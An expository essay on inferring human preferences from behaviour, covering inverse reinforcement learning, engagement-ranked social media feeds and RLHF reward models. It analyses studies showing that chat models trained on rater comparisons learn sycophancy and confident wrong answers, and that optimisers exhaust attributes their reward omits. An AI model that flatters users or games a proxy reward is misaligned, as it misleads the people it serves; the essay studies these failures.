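Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the observed behaviour. With b = 1, Alice leaves the vase intact 51 percent of the time if c is 0.04, and 49 percent if c is −0.04. A small error in measuring her behaviour can therefore make the analyst think that she wants the vase broken. Their measure treats this as a serious error because it ignores the size of the reward. If Alice is almost indifferent, a robot that gets the sign wrong does her very little harm. If she cares a great deal but is careless, her behaviour could look the same, and the mistake would do her a lot of harm.

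These results concern guarantees rather than typical performance. Few people have rewards with a hidden potential of a million, and Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding such rewards in advance might avoid some of the problem, as long as the true reward isn't excluded too. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), describes how researchers have tried to improve the model of the person by adding detail by hand or by learning the model from data. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies if the model is learned from the same behaviour as the reward, so developers need extra information, such as tasks in which they already know what the person wants.

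### What an optimiser does with an omitted attribute

If an appraiser ignores how quiet a flat is, the valuation will be wrong, but the flat will stay just as quiet. A robot acts on its reward, so it may use up things people value that the reward leaves out.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) assumes that a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Every attribute uses some of a limited supply of resources and has a minimum below which it cannot fall. The robot's reward rises with some of the attributes and ignores the others. Under these assumptions, the paper proves that if the robot's optimisation settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could reduce it a little, spend the resources on an attribute that its reward includes, and get a higher score.

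Suppose Alice's robot divides 20 units of effort between speed and care. Her satisfaction is ln(speed) + ln(care), but the robot's reward is only ln(speed). The table shows what happens as the minimum level of care falls.

| Effort on care | Robot's reward | Alice's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (an equal split) | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| Minimum of 1 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Minimum of 0.01 | 3.00 | −1.61 |
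| Minimum of 0.0001 | 3.00 | −6.21 |

The last reductions in care hardly make the robot any faster, but it makes them anyway because its reward doesn't penalize them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the person's loss can become arbitrarily large under two conditions. Pushing any attribute far enough must make the world either impossible or worse for the person, and the minimum of at least one omitted attribute must be low enough. Diminishing returns, as in Alice's case, tend to satisfy the first condition.

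Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving an attribute to its minimum "may not even be suboptimal". If Alice's satisfaction were speed + 0.1 × care, she would want the robot to put as little effort as possible into care. The assumption that every attribute competes for resources is also strong. Breaking a vase in a far corner doesn't make the robot faster, so the robot has no reason to go there. But a robot allowed to rearrange the furniture might find the corner useful.

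The difference between an appraiser and an optimiser also depends on how people use the appraisal. An economist who sets the non-use value of a coast to zero does no damage by publishing the figure, but a government that used that figure to approve every project with a positive total would gradually give up the coast for things the calculation includes.

### Varied rooms and direct questions

Watching people in more varied conditions can close some of these gaps. Cao and colleagues prove that if two people have the same reward but differ enough in their discount factors, or in what their actions lead to, their combined behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. In the broken vase example, suppose one person has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.5. If both lose 1 for each day the vase stays broken, the patient one will accept losing up to 9 on a detour to avoid breaking it, and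 the impatient one only up to 1. If both instead lose 9 once, when it breaks, they will accept the same detours. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds on this idea.

The analyst has to know both discount factors, and the two people must want the same thing. Their circumstances must also differ substantially, or small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the reward. Most importantly for the vase, the proof assumes that the analyst knows how people act in every state. Cao and colleagues note that nobody can work out the reward of a state that the demonstrations never reach, so observing a second room doesn't help if neither room has a vase on any route.

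An analyst has an advantage if they can choose the conditions people face, as Mas and Pallais could when they offered job applicants different wages for home working. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, contrasts ordinary IRL, in which the analyst only observes, with a method from consumer economics in which the analyst changes the prices a decision-maker faces and records the response. Suppose someone buys basket X on a day when basket Y is cheaper, and buys Y on a day when X is cheaper. No utility function that rises with every good can explain both purchases. If the record contains no such contradictions, either between two baskets or through a chain of them, a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat gives a family of utility functions that fit it. The analyst can then make predictions from the family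 instead of relying on one arbitrary member.

This test can detect inconsistency, but it doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because someone who consistently gets the opposite of what she wants would pass it. Krishnamurthy's version rules out this case by assuming that people prefer more of each good to less, which is the kind of outside assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say an analyst needs.

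People may also avoid something because they have no choice. If the room with the vase is locked, the robot can't learn anything about the vase from Alice's absence. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, warn that in studies of travel, a flexible reward can include the effects of closed roads, errors in location data and congestion as if they were preferences. If a closed bridge is modelled as open, the learned reward may imply that drivers dislike bridges, and it will predict their routes well until the bridge reopens. Tran and colleagues therefore want modellers to specify explicitly which actions are possible, though this is difficult in practice because analysts rarely know which routes a traveller considered. They also find little evidence on how well learned rewards predict behaviour after an actual change to a road network.

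If the data can't determine c, the robot can still keep its uncertainty about it. Suppose its prior gives a 10 percent chance that Alice would walk up to 20 steps to save the vase, and a 90 percent chance that she doesn't care. The expected value of the vase is 2 steps, so the robot takes the one-step detour. A robot that used only the most likely value, zero, would break the vase. But if the prior gives only a 1 percent chance that Alice cares, the expected value is 0.2 steps, and the robot that keeps its uncertainty breaks the vase too. Keeping uncertainty stops the robot from treating a guess about c as known, but its behaviour still depends on the prior.

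The robot could also ask Alice. With the 10 percent prior, it would otherwise always take the detour, which adds one step. If it asks first, it needs the detour only 10 percent of the time, so asking can save up to 0.9 steps on average. Alice's answer would be a stated preference, with the same problems as surveys about oil spills, although she can probably judge a vase more easily than a coastline. However, the robot can only be uncertain or ask about features in its model, so the model has to include the vase.

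Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies for omitted attributes. The first is for the robot to leave everything outside its reward unchanged, so that any gain in its reward is a real gain for the person. But a robot that doesn't know what its reward omits can't easily tell what to leave alone. The second is for the person to keep revising the reward so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. When Alice's robot puts 15 units of effort into speed and 5 into care, another unit of care is worth three times as much to her as one of speed, so she should switch its reward to care. This works if she notices what is getting worse and the robot changes the world slowly enough for her to respond, doesn't waste resources and doesn't prevent her from changing its reward.

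### Reading values from the state of a room

Shah and colleagues found that the condition of a room can give a robot information about people's preferences without any demonstrations. People have usually been living in the room long before the robot arrives, so its condition partly reflects what they want. Suppose someone who didn't care about a vase in the middle of a busy room had a 1 percent chance of breaking it each day. The vase would have about a 5 percent chance of surviving 300 days. If a careful person would never break it, an intact vase after 300 days is about 20 times as likely in a careful household as in a careless one.

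Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, applies this reasoning to whole histories. For each possible reward, it adds up the probabilities of all the sequences of actions that could have led to the room's present state. It then searches for the reward that makes the present state most probable, and combines this with the robot's instructions. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the state of the world as an implicit human choice. In its example, nobody has walked on a clean carpet beside a paved path, so the robot should probably keep off it too.

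Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small simulated rooms. They compared it with a robot that only followed its instructions and with two robots penalized for side effects. One penalty applied to any change in the room's features, and the other to changes that made some states of the room harder to reach.

| Situation | Instructions only | Either penalty | Inference from the room |
|---|---|---|---|
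| A vase on the direct route | Breaks it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| A toy train that needs a new battery, which the instructions don't mention | Lets it run down | Lets it run down | Replaces the battery |
| A vase on the robot's route but not on Alice's | Breaks it | Avoids it | Breaks it |

The penalties protect the vase without using any information about what Alice wants, but they also discourage changes she would welcome. The algorithm inferred that she wanted the train to run because one battery was gone and the train was still running. In the last row, the algorithm was told that Alice had started from a corner where no sensible route would take her past the vase. An intact vase was then equally likely whether she cared about it or not, so the estimated weight was close to zero. This is the same problem as the missing c, except that the evidence is the state of the room rather than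 a record of her steps.

When Shah and colleagues removed the information about where Alice had started and treated every starting point as equally likely, the robot avoided the vase. Some of those starting points would have taken her past the vase, so the unbroken vase now counted as evidence that she cared about it. The robot did better because it had less information, but its evidence came from journeys that Alice never made. The same reasoning could lead a robot to infer that she cares about something she has never been near.

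The algorithm also needs to know roughly how long people have been acting in the room. It learns little if it assumes too short a time. If it assumes too long, it still tends to learn what to avoid, because the vase appears to have survived for longer, but it may underestimate how much Alice wants things done. Two apples in a basket suggest some interest in apples after a few minutes, but very little after a whole day. Shah and colleagues also gave the algorithm a complete account of how the rooms worked and a list of relevant features, which nobody has for a real house.

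Their method assumes that the state of the world results from people pursuing what they want. In their example, the algorithm would not infer that people want oxygen, which everyone needs, because nobody put it in the atmosphere. The clean coast of Alaska before the spill is a similar case. The method can also make the opposite error, because people often leave the world in a state that few of them like. A robot using it in a Chinese city in 2010 might infer that residents wanted the smog, although many didn't know how bad it was and no single household could have cleared it.

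## Social media feeds trained on clicks

A household robot has only Alice's walks to learn from, while a social media company can record what millions of people click on, reply to and linger over. The company also has far more options to choose from. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* estimates that about 42 million daily users of X, formerly Twitter, write some 400 million posts a day and read only a few hundred each. The company wants to keep people entertained, but that aim is too vague to use for choosing the next post, so it uses predicted engagement as a stand-in for what each user wants.

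### How a feed ranks posts

The system removes clearly illegal posts, selects candidates and ranks them by predicting how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways, then combining the predictions using a weight for each reaction. In April 2023 Twitter predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues report in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025).

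Suppose a feed gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 27, the largest ratio that Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) give for X in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. If a user has a 10 percent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5 percent chance of replying to it, the photo scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.005, or 0.235. If she has a 2 percent chance of liking a post by a politician she can't stand and a 2 percent chance of replying, that post scores 0.56. The feed shows her the politician's post first, but she wants that order only if she enjoys the argument.

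The score measures value only if people react most to what they most want to see, and each reaction is weighted by how strongly it indicates this. A user clicks before reading the article, so the click mainly reflects the headline. Viewing time is good evidence only if she finds it easy to stop. Even her decision to keep using the platform measures its value only if leaving would give her the life she would have if the platform didn't exist.

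### The audit of Twitter's ranking

In February 2023 Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm had picked for each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The chronological tweets controlled for whom people chose to follow, since someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in any order. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

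The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations (a measure of how much the chronological tweets varied).

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets the algorithm selected also expressed more hostility towards the other side (0.24) and made readers feel worse about their political opponents (0.17).

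Engagement is some evidence of what people value, because participants slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall. But they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm's feed.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's picks. Partisanship fell almost entirely because the feed contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents. The feed also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side as the algorithm's feed did. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly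 between the two feeds.

Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell a great deal without the feed becoming more one-sided. That rule came from the researchers' view of what a good feed contains, so its success isn't evidence for ranking by stated preference alone. They also had only about twenty tweets per person to rank, half of them chosen by the algorithm, and a real platform might find civil posts from opponents that people would welcome. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the study measured their reactions at one point in time. In an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, changing the ranking had no significant effect on political polarisation within three months.

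Epstein and colleagues asked more broadly whether a feed promotes the values its users say they hold, such as tradition or caring for others. They studied 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. On average, users' stated values correlated at 0.30 with the values expressed by the accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats, and in a replication the promoted values slightly matched those of Republicans.

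Replies may explain some of this. The posts people liked or reposted fitted their stated values fairly well, but the posts they replied to fitted poorly, and for Democrats slightly conflicted with them. If people reply in order to object, a feed that weights replies heavily will show them more posts they object to. But the finding about replies rests on only about 65 of them, 6.8 percent of the 961 reactions that Epstein and colleagues recorded from 149 people, and they say a causal test is still needed. A person who values tradition may be glad to read about something else, so a mismatch in values is weaker evidence of a bad feed than a participant saying she didn't want a tweet.

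### Impulsive and considered preferences

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform that trains its feed on clicks to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest was hoping he would take it away. The paper's model divides a user into an impulsive self and a considered self, and measures value by the considered one.

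Each post gives the considered self an average value of v until she has had enough, and costs her W, the value of what she could be doing instead. After each post, she still wants more with probability q. Each post also has a probability p of gripping the impulsive self, who then goes straight on to the next. Once the considered self has had enough, she has to wait for a post that doesn't grip the impulsive self before she can leave. If she uses the app at all, then on average

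posts per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the posts she wanted and the second covers those she reads after she has had enough. Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| Feed | q | p | Posts per session | Value per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
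| More gripping | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| More gripping still | 0.9 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| Too gripping | 0.9 | 0.85 | She stops opening the app | 0 |

A company that records only session length will see the same rise from 10 posts to 14 whether it has improved the feed or made it harder to leave. If it keeps making the feed more gripping, sessions will lengthen until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a feed varies only in how gripping it is, the longest sessions are worth nothing to the user.

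Gripping posts may also be more enjoyable. If v is 1.5 + p instead of 1.5, the value of a session rises from 5 to about 9.7 as sessions lengthen to 12 posts, then falls to zero at about 24. Sessions can also lengthen without any impulse, for example if someone has to watch a series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. Engagement is a good guide when few posts are gripping and all are worth about the same to the user.

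The model shows how engagement and value can diverge, but not how often they do. It also assumes the considered self is right. As Armstrong and Mindermann argued about inferring rewards, behaviour alone can't establish which of a person's actions are mistakes.

Companies also track retention, or how many people keep coming back. In the model, the considered self decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if she expects the session to be worth at least as much as her alternative. Her return therefore puts a lower bound on the app's value to her. If people differ in what else they could be doing, the number who return will rise with the value of the feed, even when session length is a misleading measure of that value. Retention is therefore better evidence than minutes watched, provided that each person's alternative doesn't depend on how much everyone else uses the app.

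### Leaving alone and leaving together

That condition may fail on social media, because someone who leaves alone still has friends who use the platform. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) studied this with American college students in 2023. They first asked users how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. A computer would then generate an offer. If a student asked for 40 dollars and the offer was 60, she would receive 60, and if it was 30 she would keep her account. Asking for more than her true figure couldn't raise her payment, but it could lose her a deal she would have liked.

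The researchers then described a large deactivation at the student's university and asked how much she would need to be paid to leave if the other participating students had also been offered money to leave. Finally, they asked her to choose between keeping things as they were and having all the participants leave, including her. Depending on her answer, they found out how much she would pay to have everyone leave or how much she would need to be paid to accept it.

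| Choice, for four weeks | TikTok users, on average | Instagram users, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | Need $55 | Need $47 |
| Leave when others have also been asked to | Need $39 | Need $37 |
| Have all participants leave | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Among these users, 60 percent on TikTok and 46 percent on Instagram preferred that everyone leave. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked why people still used the platforms, the most common reason was fear of missing out.

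A person's own use of a platform can't reveal what she would pay for everyone to leave it, because other people stay whether or not she uses it. For example, we can set the value of a campus without TikTok at zero for each of two students.

| | Uses TikTok with everyone else | Is left out while others use it | Payment needed to leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First student | $55 | $0 | $55 |
| Second student | −$24 | −$79 | $55 |

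The second student's values are 79 dollars lower in both situations, so the difference between the situations is the same for both students. They would make the same choice at any price for access, and a feed trained on their visits would treat them alike. But the first would pay up to 55 dollars to keep TikTok on campus, and the second would pay up to 24 dollars to have it removed. Similarly, no one could infer how much the woman in Ohio valued the Alaskan coast from her purchases, because nothing she bought changed its condition.

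A company can therefore increase use by making life worse for people who don't use its product. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the iPhone, which marks out owners of other phones by showing their messages in green bubbles. In a later policy summary, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), they argue for regulating features that mainly penalise non-users. An agreement to leave together might not last without enforcement, because the average student would still have had to be paid 39 dollars to stay off TikTok after the others had been asked to leave.

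The large deactivation never happened because it required recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university, and the researchers didn't manage this anywhere. Instagram participants had estimated about a 45 percent chance that it would go ahead, and each student had only a small chance of being the one whose choice decided it, so they risked little by answering insincerely. But when the researchers asked the same questions about map apps, students on average wanted everyone to keep them, which makes it less likely that the wording or a general dislike of technology companies produced the result.

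Selection is another problem, because only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to take part. Among Instagram users who declined, 39 percent said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 percent of those willing to take part. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47 percent overall. The average Instagram result of −6 dollars also depends on a minority with strong feelings, since the median participant would have needed 10 dollars to accept everyone leaving. The evidence of a trap is stronger for TikTok, where the median was −10 dollars.

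In January 2025, the United States was about to ban TikTok, so its users faced a real prospect of all leaving at once. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, asked 900 young American users how much money they would need to give up another app if the ban took effect, or if only they left TikTok. For Instagram, the share who valued it more under the ban than if they left alone exceeded the share who valued it less by 25 percentage points. This supports the claim that what people do when only they would leave is a poor guide to what they would do if everyone left, though it doesn't show that users wanted the ban.

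### What platforms have learned from surveys

Companies could ask users what they value, but surveys about posts can suffer from the same biases as surveys about oil spills, and far fewer people answer questions than click. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which summarises a workshop with experts from seven platforms, reports that such data have much unused potential but that their quantity and quality are barriers. To make up for the shortage, companies train a model to predict how users who were never asked would have answered.

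Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on viewers' ratings, from 1 to 5, of how well a video matched their interests. Of the videos that Meta's earlier rules identified as good matches, users rated only 48.3 percent as good matches. For the new model, the figure was 63.2 percent. In a randomised test with more than 10 million users, adding the model's predictions to the ranking increased high survey ratings by 5.4 percent, reduced low ratings by 6.84 percent and increased total engagement by 5.2 percent. Meta also reports better retention.

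Two studies on short-video platforms had similar results. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a seven-day test in which training on questionnaire responses increased both reported satisfaction and watch time. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) adds a correction for bias in the satisfaction data. In another seven-day test, this correction improved retention, watch time and likes, even on a system already designed to reflect satisfaction.

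These results make it hard to argue that surveys are too sparse or biased to be useful, but they are weaker evidence that the resulting feeds are good for people. People can watch more while getting less value from it, and a week is short if they take months to tire of an app. Meta weights survey answers to correct for who responds, but this works only if people who ignore the survey resemble respondents with similar characteristics. Companies funded by advertising also have little reason to adopt a change that makes users happier but reduces watch time, so the changes they publicise may be mostly ones that raise both satisfaction and engagement.

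The results of a survey also depend on what it asks. A user might rate all 14 videos she watched highly, much as she might give a chatbot's answers a thumbs-up, and still wish she had stopped after ten. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they wanted to spend and comparing this with how much they spent. In their model, a gap of four videos means that p/(1 − p) is 4, so p is 0.8, the value for the more gripping feed in the earlier example. Neither ratings nor questions about time would reveal that she wants everyone to leave the platform.

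### Which preferences should count

The argument for considered preferences is that people form them with time to think about the consequences, such as a lost evening. But a survey answer may describe the person someone would like to be. A nurse who says she wants documentaries but watches comedy after a night shift may be choosing well. Considered preferences can also be bad for other people. Milli and colleagues found that when people could say what they wanted, they wanted less content from their political opponents, which suggests that the bias against opponents is at least partly deliberate.

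*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. A preference ranks options without giving the reasons, and some values may be impossible to compare on a single scale. Rational choice theory also doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable to act on. The paper proposes that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on.

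If people negotiated a feed's standards, they might choose ones like a newspaper editor's, such as a rule against promoting posts because they make readers angry. This could justify choosing the less hostile of two tweets that otherwise rank equally, even if some users enjoy hostile ones. But people also disagree about standards, so any negotiation needs a way to weigh what they want, and a powerful company could present its own interests as the agreed standard. Negotiation could still take account of a student who uses TikTok every day but would pay for everyone to leave, because she could argue for a campus-wide rule.

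## Chat models trained on human comparisons

A company that runs a social media feed has to guess from clicks what its users value. The developer of a chat model can show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better, which seems more direct. But many of the people who compare answers are contractors who will never use either answer, and they often can't tell which is right. The developer also has to turn their choices into a score and train the model to maximise it, which can magnify small errors.

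### From verdicts to a trained model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model's scores start as poor guesses and improve as raters choose between pairs of answers. Suppose the model scores answer A 0.3 and answer B 0.1. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that the rater will pick A 55 percent of the time. If the rater picks B, the training program raises B's score and lowers A's in proportion to 0.55, the predicted probability of A. If the rater picks A, the program raises A's score and lowers B's in proportion to 0.45, the predicted probability of B. After many thousands of pairs, the predictions match the raters' choices about as closely as the model allows. Each adjustment also changes the scores of similar answers, so the reward model can score answers that nobody has compared.

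The developer then trains the chat model against these scores. If λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from its original behaviour, perfect training would make the new probability of each answer proportional to

old probability × exp(score / λ)

Suppose the original model writes two answers equally often, and the reward model scores one of them 0.3 higher because raters prefer it 57 percent of the time. If λ is 1, the trained model writes that answer 57 percent of the time. If λ is 0.1, it writes that answer 95 percent of the time, even though the raters' preference is just as weak.

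### Judging answers for somebody else

Suppose a rater earns 50 cents per comparison, reading a pair takes one minute, and checking the facts takes ten more. If he checks every pair, his pay falls from 30 euros an hour to less than 3. A developer can pay by the hour and audit his work, but the rater still loses nothing if somebody else acts on a wrong answer. His verdict is therefore more like a reply to a survey about an oil spill than a tenant's choice of flat. Carson argued that people have reason to answer such surveys truthfully if they think the government may tax them as a result, but the rater doesn't have even that reason. However, he can see both answers, which makes his task easier than valuing a coast he has never seen. He may also be a fairer judge than the user when one answer flatters her.

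A thumbs-up in a chat app falls between a survey answer and a purchase. The user wanted the answer she is rating and may act on it, but she gives up nothing by pressing the button, and she usually presses it before she finds out whether the answer was right. Renewing a subscription is closer to a purchase, but it reflects everything the product does for her, so it is weak evidence about any one answer.

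Public collections of comparisons also put raters in different positions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes three. For HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena collects votes from members of the public who try models on an open website. In Community Alignment, which was designed to capture differences in values, people in five countries choose among four answers.

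### An error that most raters miss

Suppose a rater cares about accuracy, with a weight of 1 in the logit model. If he notices that one of two otherwise similar answers contains an error, he picks the accurate one 73 percent of the time. But he notices the error in only a fifth of pairs, and picks at random in the rest. Overall, he picks the accurate answer

0.2 × 73.1% + 0.8 × 50% = 54.6%

of the time. A reward model that assumes he always notices will fit a weight of ln(0.546 / 0.454), or about 0.19. With 10,000 such pairs, the standard error is about 0.02, and with a million it is about 0.002. More data of the same kind therefore make the developer more confident in a figure that is less than a fifth of the true one.

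A low weight matters most when accuracy competes with something easy to see. Suppose the rater also likes a confident tone, with a weight of 0.5, and always notices it. If he noticed every error, he would choose a hesitant but accurate answer over a confident but wrong one 62 percent of the time. Since he usually misses the error, he chooses the confident, wrong answer 57 percent of the time. If the original model writes both answers equally often and λ is 0.1, training on his verdicts makes the model give the wrong answer 95 percent of the time. Training on his true weights would make it give the accurate answer more than 99 percent of the time.

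If the developer knew that the rater notices a fifth of errors, she could work backwards from 54.6 percent to a weight of 1. Mas and Pallais used placebo tests to make this kind of correction for inattentive job applicants. But raters who pass a simple attention test may still miss a subtle mistake. The developer could plant errors in some answers and count how many the raters find, but planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones a model makes.

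### What comparisons alone cannot separate

In July 2026 Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proved that this problem is general. In Xing's model, attention multiplies the difference in value instead of switching on and off. If p is the probability that a rater prefers the first answer, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = h + a × d

Here d is how much better the rater would judge the first answer to be after careful thought, a is how much attention he pays to that difference, and h is his default, such as a habit of picking longer answers. For the rater who picks the accurate answer 54.6 percent of the time, the left-hand side is 0.185. The following explanations all fit this value.

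| Explanation | d | a | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| He values accuracy but rarely notices errors | 1 | 0.185 | 0 |
| He notices every error but hardly cares | 0.185 | 1 | 0 |
| He cares a great deal and almost never notices | 10 | 0.0185 | 0 |
| He dislikes accuracy, but a habit outweighs the dislike | −1 | 1 | 1.185 |

The proof is that an analyst can choose any values of d and a and still match the data exactly by setting h to the observed left-hand side minus a × d. She can do this for every pair of answers, so neither more comparisons nor a larger reward model can rule out any values of d and a. If she assumes that h is always zero, she can learn from the data which answer in each pair is better, but still not by how much. This argument has the same form as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about rewards and planners, with attention and habit in place of the planner.

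An even split between two answers can mean that raters find them about equally good or that they miss the difference. Xing calls these comparisons "hard because close" and "hard because hidden", and a standard reward model treats both as close. Hidden differences also take more comparisons to measure. When attention is low, the information in each verdict falls with the square of attention, so raters who are a tenth as attentive have to compare about a hundred times as many pairs to provide the same information.

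Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose the true values of answers A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the better answer wins every pairing, but the reasons A is better are hard to see.

| Pair | True difference | Raters who pick the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 52.5% |
| A and C | 2 | 52.5% |
| B and C | 1 | 62.2% |

If the developer collects equal numbers of each comparison and fits one score per answer, A gets 0.27, B gets 0.33 and C gets 0. B scores highest because raters can easily see that it is better than C.

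A single score per answer also implies that the log-odds add up, so the figure for A over C should equal the figure for A over B plus the figure for B over C. In the table it doesn't, because 0.1 + 0.5 is not 0.1. Xing looked for similar contradictions in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 models, and found that they made up 4.2 percent of the variation, compared with the 2.5 percent expected by chance. So a single score can't be exactly right, although it describes those votes quite well. Xing doesn't attribute the contradictions to inattention, since pooling different voters and topics could also produce them. A lack of contradictions wouldn't rule out inattention either, because the log-odds would still add up if raters missed errors equally often in every pair, or always favoured concise answers.

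Recording how long raters take to choose might help. In a vision experiment, 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times gave information about the size of the difference that a single choice did not. Xing suggests that annotation platforms release these times. But a rater who completely misses an error has no reason to hesitate, so a quick verdict wouldn't show that he had checked.

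### Estimating the weight of each feature

Researchers can study comparisons much as Rosen's followers study house prices, by regressing people's judgements on the features of the answers. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of 900 texts, mostly written by language models, and another group mark ten kinds of error in them. Six of the ten lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request had much smaller effects.

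This could mean that raters don't mind factual errors much, or that they rarely find them. A second experiment supports the latter. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models sound more or less sure of themselves, then checked a sample of the answers carefully. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, though they contained fewer. As with home working and wages, an analyst who relied on the crowdworkers' judgements would get the sign of the relationship wrong, concluding that cautious answers are less accurate.

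In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, then used the features to predict which answer people chose. The predictions were right 71.3 percent of the time, about as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Agreeing with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

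But agreeing with a user who is right is good service. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta therefore had a language model judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was chosen than the less agreeable one.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
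| All claims | 10.6 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | 14.5 | 14.2 | 4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | 3.4 | 23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too simple to say raters generally reward flattery, and the differences between the columns support this. But the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid claims is still large. In HH-RLHF, excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer 59 percent of the time, which is enough for training to produce a strong habit of agreeing if nothing else in the reward opposes it. A reward model may also learn to reward agreement with valid claims and then reward agreement with invalid ones.

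These studies can only find features that the researchers thought of. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a program to find the main ways in which paired answers differ, and then had a language model describe each one. They distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure from those its raters express. If both answers in every pair take a secular view, for example, the dataset can't show whether people prefer a religious one, just as Alice's walks showed nothing about vases that no route passed. In two of the seven datasets they studied, raters were given the same instructions about discussing values, but the datasets measured different things. In one, the answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style and in whether they engaged with the question. In the other, a single model was asked for four answers reflecting diverse values, and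 these differed more in substance.

Raters' expressed preferences also varied. Chatbot Arena voters were 31 percentage points less likely to choose an answer if it refused the request, often because the other answer contained the harmful material they had asked for. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability made an answer 34 points less likely to be chosen, even though three-quarters of the raters were politically left or centre. In the examples Movva and colleagues examined, sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model could still learn that people dislike the subject, and give lower scores to answers that mention it even when it is relevant.

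Weights from such regressions also depend on the form of the model. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that wrongly assuming a linear relationship can distort which criteria appear to matter most. For example, a rater might ignore one small slip but reject any answer with two, and a straight line would describe neither reaction. Movva and colleagues also left out questions with objectively correct answers, so their results provide little evidence about how raters weigh accuracy.

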